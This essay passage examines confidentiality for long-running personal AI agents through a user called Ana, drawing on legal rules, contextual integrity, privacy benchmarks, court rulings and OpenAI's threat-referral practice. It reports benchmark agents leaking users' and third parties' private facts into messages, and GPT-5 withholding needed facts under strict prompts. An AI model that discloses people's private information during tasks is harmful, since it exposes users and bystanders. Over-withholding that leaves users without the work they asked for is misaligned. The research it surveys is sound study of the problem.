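The American Bar Association's model rule for lawyers, *Rule 1.6*, forbids a lawyer to reveal "information relating to the representation of a client" without the client's informed consent. That includes facts the lawyer found in somebody else's files, as well as what the client said. The rule has exceptions for emergencies, such as preventing a death, and a broader one for disclosures the client implicitly authorised by asking for the work. The association can only propose rules, but states adopt them, and the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985) uses almost the same wording.

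The rule exists to let clients talk freely. Its official comment, which the law firm McGuireWoods quotes, explains that a lawyer needs clients to be frank "even as to embarrassing or legally damaging subject matter". Ana's agent needs her to be just as frank. She would not have asked it about side effects if she had expected her employer to hear about them.

Doctors owe a similar duty for a similar reason, since a patient who fears gossip will leave out symptoms. The American health-privacy rules known as HIPAA also limit how much can be disclosed. Hospitals, insurers and their contractors must make reasonable efforts to disclose only "the minimum necessary to accomplish the intended purpose", according to the regulation as reproduced in *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* by the law firm Bricker Graydon. The limit applies even when the recipient is entitled to some of the patient's information.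 A hospital that bills an insurer for a broken wrist should send the record of the wrist and leave out the psychiatric notes. The limit doesn't apply when clinicians share information for treatment, because a doctor who trimmed the record might remove something the next doctor needed.

In English law, a claim for breach of confidence doesn't require a contract or a professional relationship. Under *Coco v Clark* (1969), a claimant normally has to prove that the information was confidential in nature, that the defendant received it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence, and that the defendant used it without permission, usually to the claimant's detriment. The duty arises if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have realised that the information was given in confidence. Ana's novel fits this well, because it is unpublished and anyone would understand that she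 pasted it in only for editing.

### Why these rules fit an agent poorly

A lawyer seldom tells a stranger about a client's affairs, and usually thinks about it first, but Ana's agent may write to a restaurant, a clinic, a landlord and a recruiter in one morning. The lawyers' rule would allow nearly all of these messages under its exception for implied authority. Maryland's version, *Md. R. Att'y 19-301.6*, lets a lawyer disclose what is "appropriate in carrying out the representation", for example by admitting a fact that nobody could properly dispute. That is very little guidance for software that makes such decisions all day, though it is enough for a trained person who makes them a few times a week.

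The same Maryland comment lets lawyers in a firm share a client's information with each other unless the client objects. An agent that uses one memory store for all its tasks shares information even more widely by default.

The "minimum necessary" standard is closer to what an agent needs, but it relies on an office to apply it. According to HHS, the US health department, an organisation can use standard protocols for routine disclosures but must review others individually against set criteria. This suits a hospital, which sends the same kind of form to the same insurers every day. An agent's messages vary much more, and if Ana had to review every fact in them, the agent would save her little work. HIPAA also wouldn't normally bind the agent's provider if Ana had hired it herself, because the provider wouldn't be working for her hospital or insurer.

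Limiting the agent to repeating only what is strictly necessary can also be too restrictive. When Ana apologises to a friend for missing a birthday, she doesn't need to explain why she missed it, but an apology without an explanation would be cold. She would want the agent to mention that she has been moving house, but perhaps not why she is moving.

The law on breach of confidence is least useful for the agent's daily decisions about what to repeat. A court decides whether a disclosure was wrong after it has happened, and only if somebody noticed and could afford to sue. The agent has to decide before it sends the message, and it can't work out who may receive a fact just from knowing that the fact is "confidential".

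### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more useful test in 2004. Under her theory of contextual integrity, privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. The same fact can therefore be fine to share with the family group and wrong to share with a colleague, as *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) observes.

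The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person it is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent, or because a law requires it. If one of the five changes, an acceptable flow can become a violation.

The agent could mention Ana's antidepressants in any of three messages. In each, the agent is the sender, Ana is the subject, and the information is about her health.

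**The pharmacist.** Ana asks the agent to order something for a bad back. Some common painkillers raise the risk of bleeding when taken with certain antidepressants, so the agent should give the pharmacist the name and dose of her antidepressant, even if she didn't think to mention it. The pharmacist receives this information in professional confidence, to check for interactions. The same norms don't entitle the pharmacist to hear about her separation.

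**The airline.** To book a flight, the agent needs to give the airline Ana's name, her dates and perhaps a meal preference. Telling the airline about her antidepressants would break the norms of buying a ticket, even if nobody read the information. If she is worried about taking her pills abroad, the agent can ask what papers a passenger needs for prescription medicine. The type of information shared is then a general question about travel rather than her diagnosis.

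**The employer.** An employer includes at least two recipients with different norms. Her manager should hear nothing about the drug. If it makes her drowsy and she wants to start work later, the company's occupational health nurse may need a doctor's letter about the drowsiness, but the manager needs to know only the new hours.

Refusing to answer can also reveal a secret. If the manager asks whether Ana is looking for another job, and the agent replies "I can't discuss that" only when she is, the manager can infer that she is looking. To prevent this, the agent would have to decline every such question in the same words, even in the years when she has no plans to leave.

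One objection to the theory is that existing norms may be bad or unclear. In some workplaces, managers expect to know exactly why somebody is ill. Nissenbaum favors established norms by default, but allows people to overturn one by showing that a different flow of information would better serve the setting's values and purposes. People can still disagree about whether it would, and norms for what AI agents may pass on have had only a few years to form.

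People also differ in what they keep private. Some talk openly about taking antidepressants because they want to reduce the stigma, and others haven't told their sisters. When a fact is about Ana herself, the agent should follow her wishes, whether they are stricter or looser than the usual norm, and rely on the norm only when it doesn't know her wishes. If the agent has a good memory, she has to tell it only once that her aunt is not to know.

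### Do models follow these norms?

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people. Each person had about 147 stored facts covering health, money, work, law and relationships. Each also had about 46 errands, such as applying for a loan or describing symptoms in an emergency room. For each errand, the model received all of the person's facts and wrote a message to the recipient.

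The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether each fact belonged in each message from three points of view, ranging from someone strict about privacy to someone who hardly cares. They scored only the cases where all three views agreed, which left out the borderline ones that people would argue about. They counted a fact as leaked only if the message stated it in full, so the scoring was lenient.

They tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and open models from Meta (Llama 3.3 70B), Alibaba (Qwen-3 32B) and Mistral (a 7B model). Each model attempted every errand five times. Qwen-3 32B leaked 69% of the facts it should have kept from somebody, and GPT-4o leaked the fewest, at 15%. A fact counted as leaked if the model revealed it at least once over all the errands, so 69% is not the share of messages that contained a leak. GPT-4o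 was also the least useful, since it passed on only 44% of the facts its errands required, compared with 58% for Qwen-3 32B.

In one leak, a message to a landlord during a lease negotiation revealed that the user's nursing licence had been suspended. More often, GPT-5 chose the right subject but shared too much about it. Its messages to a financial aid office included 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14% of those it should not have received.

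GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the protected facts after one errand and 9.6% after 40, rising to 25% when it did each errand five times. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added facts that were inappropriate for the errand and kept the useful ones constant, GPT-5 leaked more, and its messages became no more complete. By that measure, a store that has grown for six years is a bigger risk than a new one, even for errands that haven't changed.

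Newer models still share information they shouldn't. Goel and Gurevych gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks involving calendars, messages and to-do lists, and on average the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although Gemini was the best at including the information a task required. Some of these disclosures were minor. When a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a woman called Nora the remaining items on a to-do list, it sent all twelve, including the vet and the dry-cleaner. Many users would not mind that, but an agent that does this would also send Nora a reminder to call a divorce lawyer if it were on the list.

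*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents, built from eight recent models and four kinds of agent software, on 936 tasks. On a single run, the share of tasks in which an agent leaked information ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's software. Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, so a model's low leak rate in one kind of software may not hold in another. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, and Goel and Gurevych also searched for difficult cases. Both studies' figures are therefore better for comparing agents than for predicting how often one will leak in ordinary use.

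The agents were much better at protecting facts that look sensitive. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers they should have protected, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They leaked most from calendars. This is bad for Ana because her most damaging secrets, such as an interview with a recruiter or a viewing of a one-bedroom flat, look like ordinary calendar entries.

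### Why duration matters

A small risk per task adds up over several years. Let *p* be the chance that the agent leaks something during one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in *n* tasks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.1% risk of a leak in each task, it has a 39% chance of at least one leak over 500 tasks. With a 1% risk, the chance is over 99%. If Ana's agent writes to outsiders five times a week, it completes 500 tasks in under two years. Over six years it completes about 1,560, and a 0.1% risk per task gives a 79% chance of at least one leak. To keep the six-year chance below 5%, the agent could leak in no more than about one task in 30,000.

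The assumption of independence matters because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks and get the others right. When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46.0% of them. With independent runs, its single-run rate of 32.5% would have implied 86%. Ana's risk is lower than the formula suggests if she mostly repeats a few safe errands, and closer to it if she keeps finding new kinds of work for the agent. Her risk also rises as the memory store fills, because *p* increases.

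Not every leak does harm, and a single number doesn't distinguish telling a hotel about Ana's taste in pillows from telling her manager about the recruiters. But Ana can't undo the serious leaks. A doctor's receptionist who leaked a patient's secret once in every thousand phone calls would be unfit for the job, despite seeming careful for months.

### Secrets that no single conversation contains

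An agent can also reveal something Ana never told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a later session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Together these facts show when and where the user is going to counselling, though each reveals little alone. If the user then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent might mention the counselling, although the list doesn't require it.

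Their test, MemJoin, consists of 288 invented cases like this. In each case, the secret can be worked out only by combining sessions. Six memory systems (A-Mem, LangMem, Mem0, MemGPT, MemoryBank and SimpleMem) each processed the sessions in order and later retrieved up to five records for an ordinary task. The model Qwen3.5-9B wrote all the answers. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the complete secret and tied it to the right person.

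The model disclosed secrets in 5.9% (LangMem) to 13.9% (A-Mem) of cases when it used a memory system, in 22.9% when it received the full history instead, and in none when it had no history. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and every combination of model and memory system disclosed some secrets. These are fairly small open models, and Qwen3.5-9B reliably completed only 14% to 20% of the tasks with the six memory systems, so the figures don't necessarily apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

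The lower disclosure rates don't show that the memory systems protected anyone, because some had just failed to store or retrieve part of the secret. With LangMem, the service, the place and the date all reached the model in only 60% of trials. All three reached it every time with A-Mem, MemGPT and the full history, yet the disclosure rates were 13.9% for A-Mem, 11.1% for MemGPT and 22.9% for the full history. So the presence of the sensitive details doesn't predict whether the model will put them together.

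Yang and colleagues then reduced disclosure by breaking the links between records. In 207 cases, they replaced each name or code shared between records with a different label in each place. In the counselling example, the date, clinic and programme would remain visible, but the booking code connecting them would be gone. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem, from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT, and from 25.6% to 8.7% when the model read the original sessions as separate items. The model had been using the shared names and codes to link the details to one person.

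A provider that checks a memory store for sensitive words would get the same result before and after that change. It would also miss a secret that the agent inferred, such as Ana's separation. To find such a secret, the provider has to test what the agent can infer from several records together and whether it repeats the inference to other people.

### Organising memory by subject or by audience

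The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be discreet. When Mireshghallah and colleagues tried this on GPT-5, stricter wording mainly made it share less of everything, including what the errand needed. Goel and Gurevych had more success by making the agent state who the recipient was and what that person could properly receive before writing. Across three models, this reduced leaks in the tasks the models attempted from 51.7% to 16.2% and raised the share of answers containing all the necessary information from 63% to 86%. Some of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the tasks, since even Goel and Gurevych's plain instruction to read only the required fields worked fairly well, but telling an agent to consider who will read a message is still better than telling it to be careful.

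A provider can also organise the memory store by domain, such as health or money. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, compared this with the usual unsorted list on seven models, using the PersistBench tests. The best version, which let the sorting model invent new groups, reduced leaks between domains by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from about 56%, without making the models worse at using relevant memories. A stricter search that passed on only the closest matches cut leaks to 24.4%, but it raised the rate at which models failed to make good use of relevant memories from 23.3% to 71.3%.

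Grouping helps only modestly because the model still sees everything, and the headings just make it easier to ignore the wrong parts. They help least with facts that belong in several groups, as many of Ana's do. Her separation concerns relationships, housing, money and law, and the model could include it in a letter to her landlord because of any of those headings. The tests used at most about 16 memories per question, so they don't measure how well grouping would work with thousands.

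Organising memory by audience is stricter. In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) proposes that each stored fact carry a list of the people who were present when the agent learned it. Before the model sees anything, the software compares that list with the people in the current conversation and admits a fact only if:

people present now ⊆ people present then

The agent may repeat a private fact only if everyone present now was also present when it recorded the fact. Suppose Ana tells her sister about the separation in a chat that includes the agent. The agent can use that fact the next time the two sisters talk. If their aunt joins, the software leaves the fact out of the prompt, so the model can't reveal it even if it misjudges the situation. If the software can't tell who is present, it includes only public facts.

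In Liu's 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the prompt. That result follows from the rule, so it shows that the software applied the rule correctly, not that the rule is the right one. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) extends the rule to summaries. If a summary can't be separated into its sources, only people who could see all of them can see it, and sharing a fact with a wider audience requires explicit permission. Across 10,000 invented histories, no forbidden fact entered a prompt under the rule, while a memory search without it let one into 82% of prompts.

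For a personal agent, the rule blocks too much in some cases and too little in others. Ana mentioned her antidepressants only to the agent, so it can't tell the pharmacist about them without a grant. But when she privately asks the agent to draft a letter to her landlord, the model can use her whole memory store because she is the only person present. Designers would have to count the letter's recipient as present too. The rule also covers only one of the five parameters, the recipient. If Ana had allowed the pharmacist to know about the antidepressants, the rule would let the agent mention them in a message to the pharmacist about parking.

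The two methods work better together. The audience limit can keep facts away from the model that writes to a given person, and grouping by subject can help that model choose among the rest. Ana would find grants tiresome in the first month, when she would have to approve the pharmacist, the accountant and the clinic one by one. After that the agent could remember her approvals, which is one of the few ways a long memory makes confidentiality easier.

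A filter can also check each message before the agent sends it. Goel and Gurevych tested one that had no information about the task, and it deleted so much that the share of answers containing the necessary information fell from 63% to 23%. Yang and colleagues gave their filter a description of what the task permitted, and it removed nearly all the disclosures without that loss. But they wrote the permissions in advance, and a real agent would have to work them out itself.

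Training also affects discretion, sometimes by accident. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models on ordinary, harmless conversations about people's feelings. The models' scores on a test of what to share fell by 20% to 24%, while their scores on a standard safety test hardly changed. Training on office tasks in which the assistant used whatever information it could find without asking did far more damage, but the same tasks did almost none when the assistant asked permission first. A provider that makes Ana's agent warmer or more proactive could therefore make it indiscreet without noticing, unless it also tests for discretion.

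Models can also be trained to disclose less. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reprints the summary of a study that used about 700 artificial examples to teach models to reason about what to disclose, which substantially reduced inappropriate sharing. When Yang and colleagues tested a model trained this way on MemJoin, it disclosed fewer secrets than the original model but still disclosed some, and it completed fewer of the tasks that needed details from memory.

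### Other people in Ana's memory store

Ana's mother and husband never agreed to be in her memory store. Agents leak facts about people like them as well as about their users. In a test by Guo and colleagues, a recruiter asked for an update on a job applicant, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra sent the hiring manager details from the applicant's background check. In a test by Goel and Gurevych, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three people into a status update for their manager's colleague.

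The lawyers' rule protects such people only indirectly. If Ana told a lawyer about her mother's dementia, the lawyer would have to keep it secret as part of Ana's case, but Ana, not her mother, could consent to its release.

English law gives her mother more protection. In *Campbell v MGN* (2004), the House of Lords held a newspaper liable for publishing details of the model Naomi Campbell's drug addiction treatment, although she had never confided in the newspaper. Someone who learns obviously private information can owe a duty to the person it concerns, even if the two have no relationship. Ana's husband might also rely on an older case. In the 1960s a court stopped the Duke of Argyll and a newspaper from publishing what his former wife had told him in confidence during their marriage. The same duty may cover what Ana's husband told her at home, even though she later typed it into an agent.

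Contextual integrity also accounts for these people separately, because it distinguishes the subject of the information from the sender. When Ana asks the agent how to help her mother remember to take her tablets, she is sharing her mother's illness in order to care for her, and few people would object. If the agent then tells Ana's manager that she needs Thursday off for the dementia clinic, it breaks the norms for her mother as well as for Ana. The agent could instead say that Ana has a family appointment.

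Liu's audience rule works well for people who talk to the agent. If Ana's sister tells it something in private, the agent can't repeat it to their aunt. But Ana's mother has never been in a conversation with the agent, so she isn't in the audience for anything. The clinic's emails about her went only to Ana and the clinic. If she asked the agent about her own diagnosis, the rule would withhold it. To protect her, the memory store would have to record whom a fact is about as well as who received it.

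The agent doesn't act for Ana's mother or husband and owes them no loyalty, so it may tell Ana's divorce lawyer about her husband's money worries, as clients ordinarily do. But it does owe them confidentiality. When the agent chooses for itself what to include in a message, it should be more careful with facts about them than with facts about Ana, because she can consent to disclosures about herself but not on their behalf. If she explicitly asks it to tell her aunt about the diagnosis, it should, since families share such news and she could phone her aunt herself. If she asks it, out of spite, to tell her husband's employer about his temper, it should refuse.

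The provider has a stricter duty, because it has no family reasons for knowing any of this. It should not build a profile of Ana's mother, sell what it knows about her, or use her illness to choose advertisements for Ana. European data-protection law similarly exempts what people do for purely personal purposes, but not the companies that supply the means to do it.

The provider should also store less about other people. If a friend cancels lunch because of a miscarriage, the agent needs to record only the cancellation. It is harder to decide whether Ana's mother should see what the agent holds about her. The mother's diagnosis is in the same messages as Ana's complaints about looking after her, so showing her the record would reveal what Ana said in confidence. The provider can usually reduce that conflict only by keeping fewer messages. Once the divorce is over, for example, Ana will have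 little use for six years of notes about her husband's temper, and the agent should offer to delete them.

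## When may or must the confidence be broken?

Suppose Ana's agent refuses to tell her husband about her debt, as it should. His divorce lawyer then gets a court order for her records, and he learns the amount. The agent has kept its duty of confidentiality, which governs what it or its provider may disclose by choice. That duty doesn't entitle anyone to defy a court. To keep the records from the court, Ana would need privilege, a rule of evidence that lets people withhold certain confidential communications.

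American accountants owe their clients confidentiality, but federal law gives them no general privilege, so a court can make them testify about a client's books. Robbins explains in *Against an AI Privilege* that judges keep privileges rare because each one hides relevant facts. The US Supreme Court starts from the principle that the public "has a right to every man's evidence". Even if a provider accepted every duty Lange lists, a court could still make it give evidence about a user.

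Lawyers have begun to use chat records. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, since much evidence never becomes public. In one case, a teenager sued four social media companies over addiction and harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about the settlement money.

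### Heppner and Tate

After learning that prosecutors were investigating him for fraud, Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, used Claude in 2025 to produce reports on his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. FBI agents searched his home under a warrant that November and took 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed that the documents were privileged, but Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, rejected the claim in *United States v. Heppner*. He believed that no American court had decided the question before.

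Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim, but Rakoff also found that the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected what they typed, trained Claude on it, and might disclose it to third parties, including regulators. He thought it was a closer question whether Heppner had used Claude for the purpose of legal advice. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their assistant, as an accountant sometimes does. They hadn't, and sharing the documents with them afterwards didn't make the documents privileged.

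Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy when he created them.

A Texas judge took a different view four months later. Kris Tate had used ChatGPT to think through a commercial dispute, and the other side demanded the conversations. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), Judge Grant Dorfman read them privately and ruled on 3 June that a non-lawyer's chats can qualify as work product. The Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", and Dorfman took that to include Tate's own preparation. *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect* (Schwegmann and Barnes, 2026) points out that the federal rule has nearly the same wording, so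 the two judges interpreted similar language differently.

Dorfman also held that Tate had not lost work-product protection by typing his thoughts into ChatGPT. Two federal courts had already reasoned that a party loses this protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get it. Tate still had to hand over some pages, name the tool, and disclose which of the other side's documents he had given it. The ruling isn't final and doesn't concern attorney–client privilege.

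*AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler) argues that Rakoff got the existing law wrong. Attorney–client privilege already extends to an interpreter or accountant whose help is necessary for legal advice, even if the client chose that person. Roth and Wexler would apply the same test to chatbots, and accept that Heppner might have failed it. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) agrees with Rakoff's result but objects to his reliance on the privacy policy, because ordinary cloud services have similar terms and lawyers and clients store privileged documents on them every day.

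That objection matters a great deal for an agent that can read someone's email. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. Ana's mailbox contains letters from her divorce lawyer. On Rakoff's reasoning, she might lose the privilege in them by asking the agent to summarise her inbox, which would be absurd. Curl and Kshirsagar would instead ask whether she took reasonable steps to keep the letters confidential.

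Even Dorfman's approach would protect only a small part of what the agent knows. Ana's questions for her divorce lawyer might qualify as work product. Her debt, her antidepressants and most of her late-night messages would not, because she wasn't preparing for litigation when the agent learned about them.

### What the provider owes when a court asks

A provider must obey a valid court order, but it can choose how readily it gives way. Its duty of confidentiality should require it to contest a demand that is too broad, to hand over no more than the court orders, and, unless the law forbids it, to tell Ana about the demand so she can object. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* describes a business dispute in which one side subpoenaed OpenAI for an opponent's prompts, uploads and outputs, and the judge refused to allow it.

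Privilege is also a poor defence against a search warrant. Roth and Wexler cite a June 2026 order in which a court refused to let privilege block a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT conversations. Lawyers can still argue afterwards about which seized documents prosecutors may read.

People's conversations may also be disclosed in lawsuits that have nothing to do with them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that a federal court upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs to news organisations and others suing it over copyright. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first. Removing them protects someone who once asked for a recipe better than it protects Ana, whose conversations cover an unpublished novel, her mother's clinic and her job. Someone who knew her could recognise her from these subjects without seeing her name.

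When a memory store is used as evidence, the system's inferences can also be mistaken for the user's own statements. Suppose it contains the line "Ana plans to leave her husband", which the software inferred from her search for flats. A lawyer could read that out as though Ana had admitted it. A provider that has to produce such records should mark which entries are the user's own words and which are the system's inferences, and courts should treat the inferences with suspicion.

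The provider could also design the service so that it has little to hand over. *AI Privilege*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes systems that process a conversation in an isolated environment, where the company can't read or keep it. A court generally can't compel a company to produce what it can't access. Copies on the user's own devices can still be obtained, however, and Heppner's documents came from his home.

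### Should there be an AI privilege?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants the law to go further. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), he argues that society protects what people tell doctors and lawyers because it benefits from their openness, and that conversations with AI need the same protection. He would allow exceptions for threats to life, plans to harm others and dangers to society at large. Ifrah Law's *AI Conversations Feel Private. Could They Be Privileged?* traces his proposal to an order that made OpenAI keep chats it might otherwise have deleted at users' request. Simple Justice's *Chatbot, The Snitch* (2025) quotes a similar proposal by the writer Nils Gilman that would let users mark a session as protected in the app's settings.

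An Arizona bill, *artificial intelligence; privileged communications* (Arizona House of Representatives, 2026), would have made a conversation with an AI privileged whenever the same conversation with a human professional would have been. The bill died in June 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

The argument from fairness is stronger than Altman's. Curl and Kshirsagar observe that a rich client can hire an interpreter at $50 to $150 an hour, or a forensic accountant at $300 to $500, and keep the privilege, while a poorer client who gets the same help from a chatbot may lose the privilege. Roth and Wexler add that some Americans face criminal charges without a lawyer, and that the government could read their whole strategy before trial.

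Robbins replies that a privilege protects a relationship with a person who has enforceable duties and can lose a licence. Rakoff quotes Robbins's phrase "a trusting human relationship" and adds that no such relationship could exist between a user and a platform such as Claude. A law making providers fiduciaries would answer part of this objection, because somebody would owe Ana enforceable duties. But accountants can owe such duties and still have no general privilege.

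Robbins also objects on practical grounds that people could pass incriminating material through a chatbot to hide it, and that companies could use the privilege to keep regulators from examining their systems. He sees no evidence that users need a privilege before they will confide, because they already do. But many users may confide only because they don't know that a court can read what they type, and they could become more guarded as cases like the teenager's become better known.

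In *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), Jeremy Bentham attacked even lawyer-client privilege. Its defenders said that clients would stop confiding in their lawyers without it. Bentham answered that an innocent client has nothing for a lawyer to betray, and a guilty one would merely get less help in escaping justice.

Bentham's argument assumes that people know which facts will hurt them and that only the guilty have such facts. An innocent person may have quarrelled with the victim the night before the crime. A divorce may have no guilty party, but Ana's husband could still use the fact that she takes antidepressants to make her look unfit to manage money. Bentham himself made an exception for confessions to Catholic priests, partly because he thought forcing priests to testify would seldom help a court and would greatly harm believers. The same reasoning gives some support to a privilege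 for AI, since a court gains no evidence from conversations people are too frightened to have.

A general privilege would still be a mistake for a long-lived agent. Under the Arizona bill, Ana's question about side effects might have been privileged, but her question about flats would not have been, so a court would have to sort six years of mixed conversations one by one. Roth and Wexler's necessity test would protect legal preparation better. For other sensitive conversations, Robbins proposes laws that limit how long providers keep them and how they use them, with a judge supervising access. Ana would gain more from these limits, because they would apply even if nobody ever sued her.

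OpenAI's arguments in court have also weakened Altman's case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the company's defence that a user had agreed to terms under which her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". A company that wants judges to treat its users' conversations like a patient's conversations with a doctor should first accept a doctor's duty to keep them confidential.

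### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned Poddar, thought he was rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

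In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that if a patient presents a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaking the patient's confidence. The duty applies if the therapist recognises the danger, or should have recognised it by the standards of the profession. People often call this a duty to warn, but a warning is only one way to meet it, and the therapist may need to call the police or take some other step.

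Justice William Clark, dissenting, thought the duty could cause more violence than it prevented. Dangerous people would avoid treatment, or hide their violent thoughts from the therapist who might have helped. Therapists can't reliably predict violence, so they would also report or confine many patients who would never have hurt anyone.

Some evidence supports Clark's view. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states with different rules and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. That effect is surprisingly large, since most killers are probably not in therapy, and unmeasured differences between the states may explain some of it. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that more reporting reduces violence.

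The moral philosopher Sissela Bok explains what the therapist is weighing better than either judge does. In *Secrets* (1982), she bases confidentiality on people's control over information about themselves, respect for the relationships in which they share it, the promise of silence, and the benefit to society when people can safely seek help. She considers these reasons strong but not absolute. Ana's control over her own secrets doesn't include a right to have others conceal a plan to injure her husband, and nobody is entitled to promise her silence about one. Bok also warns that professionals invoke confidentiality to protect themselves. A provider might do the same by citing its users' privacy to hide its own failure to act.

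### OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI uses software to detect users who may be planning violence and sends their conversations to human reviewers. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many users were furious to learn that OpenAI was scanning their conversations at all.

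A few months later, critics attacked OpenAI for reporting too little. In June 2025 its software had flagged the account of a user in Canada. Reviewers banned the account, but the company did not tell the police because, according to its letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, they found no "credible and imminent planning". On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026) reports that Solomon summoned the company's representatives after learning of the ban.

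The ban had not kept the killer off ChatGPT. OpenAI found a second account only after the police had named the suspect, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. The company has since changed its rules for referrals. It says it would refer the first account to the police if it found it today, Island Social Trends reports. It also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, describes talks about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decides to notify the police.

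Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June and belonged to people who hurt no one, so it's impossible to say whether the company's old threshold for calling the police was unreasonable or only looks unreasonable afterwards. The ban is easier to criticise because, while a therapist who is worried about a patient can at least keep seeing them, OpenAI cut off its only contact with the user without telling anyone who could have stepped in.

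OpenAI's current rule, set out in *Our commitment to community safety*, is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. One referral in Florida seems to have worked as intended. TechSpot reports that OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The police found that he had been sending her anonymous messages, and he later pleaded guilty to stalking and making threats. OpenAI has not published how many referrals it makes, so outsiders cannot compare this case with any mistaken referrals.

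### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a provider has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. Its detector catches 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flagged user in 1,000 is dangerous, even though the detector is far better than any real one is likely to be. Nearly all the flags are false alarms because there are far more harmless users than dangerous ones.

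Human review helps a great deal, but it must be extremely accurate to be enough. If reviewers recognise 99% of the true cases and wrongly pass on 1% of the false ones, the police receive about 98 real warnings and 1,000 mistaken ones. For half the warnings to be real, reviewers could pass on no more than about one false alarm in 1,000. They would also be reading the same words that misled the detector, so they may well make some of the same mistakes.

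These figures describe a single check of each user. False alarms add up with repeated checks, just as leaks do over time. If the provider checks every month, a harmless user has about a 7% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in six years (1 − 0.999⁷²). That would be about seven million people, or fewer if the errors fall repeatedly on the same users, such as crime writers and people who work with violent offenders.

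A false report can do serious damage. If the police visited Ana about a threat she never meant, her husband's lawyer would bring it up in the divorce. Her provider would also have disclosed her private messages to people who had no reason to see them. Missing a real threat may lead to someone's death. That justifies accepting many false alarms at the first stage, where they only prompt a closer look, but not sending all of them to the police.

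### What six years of context adds

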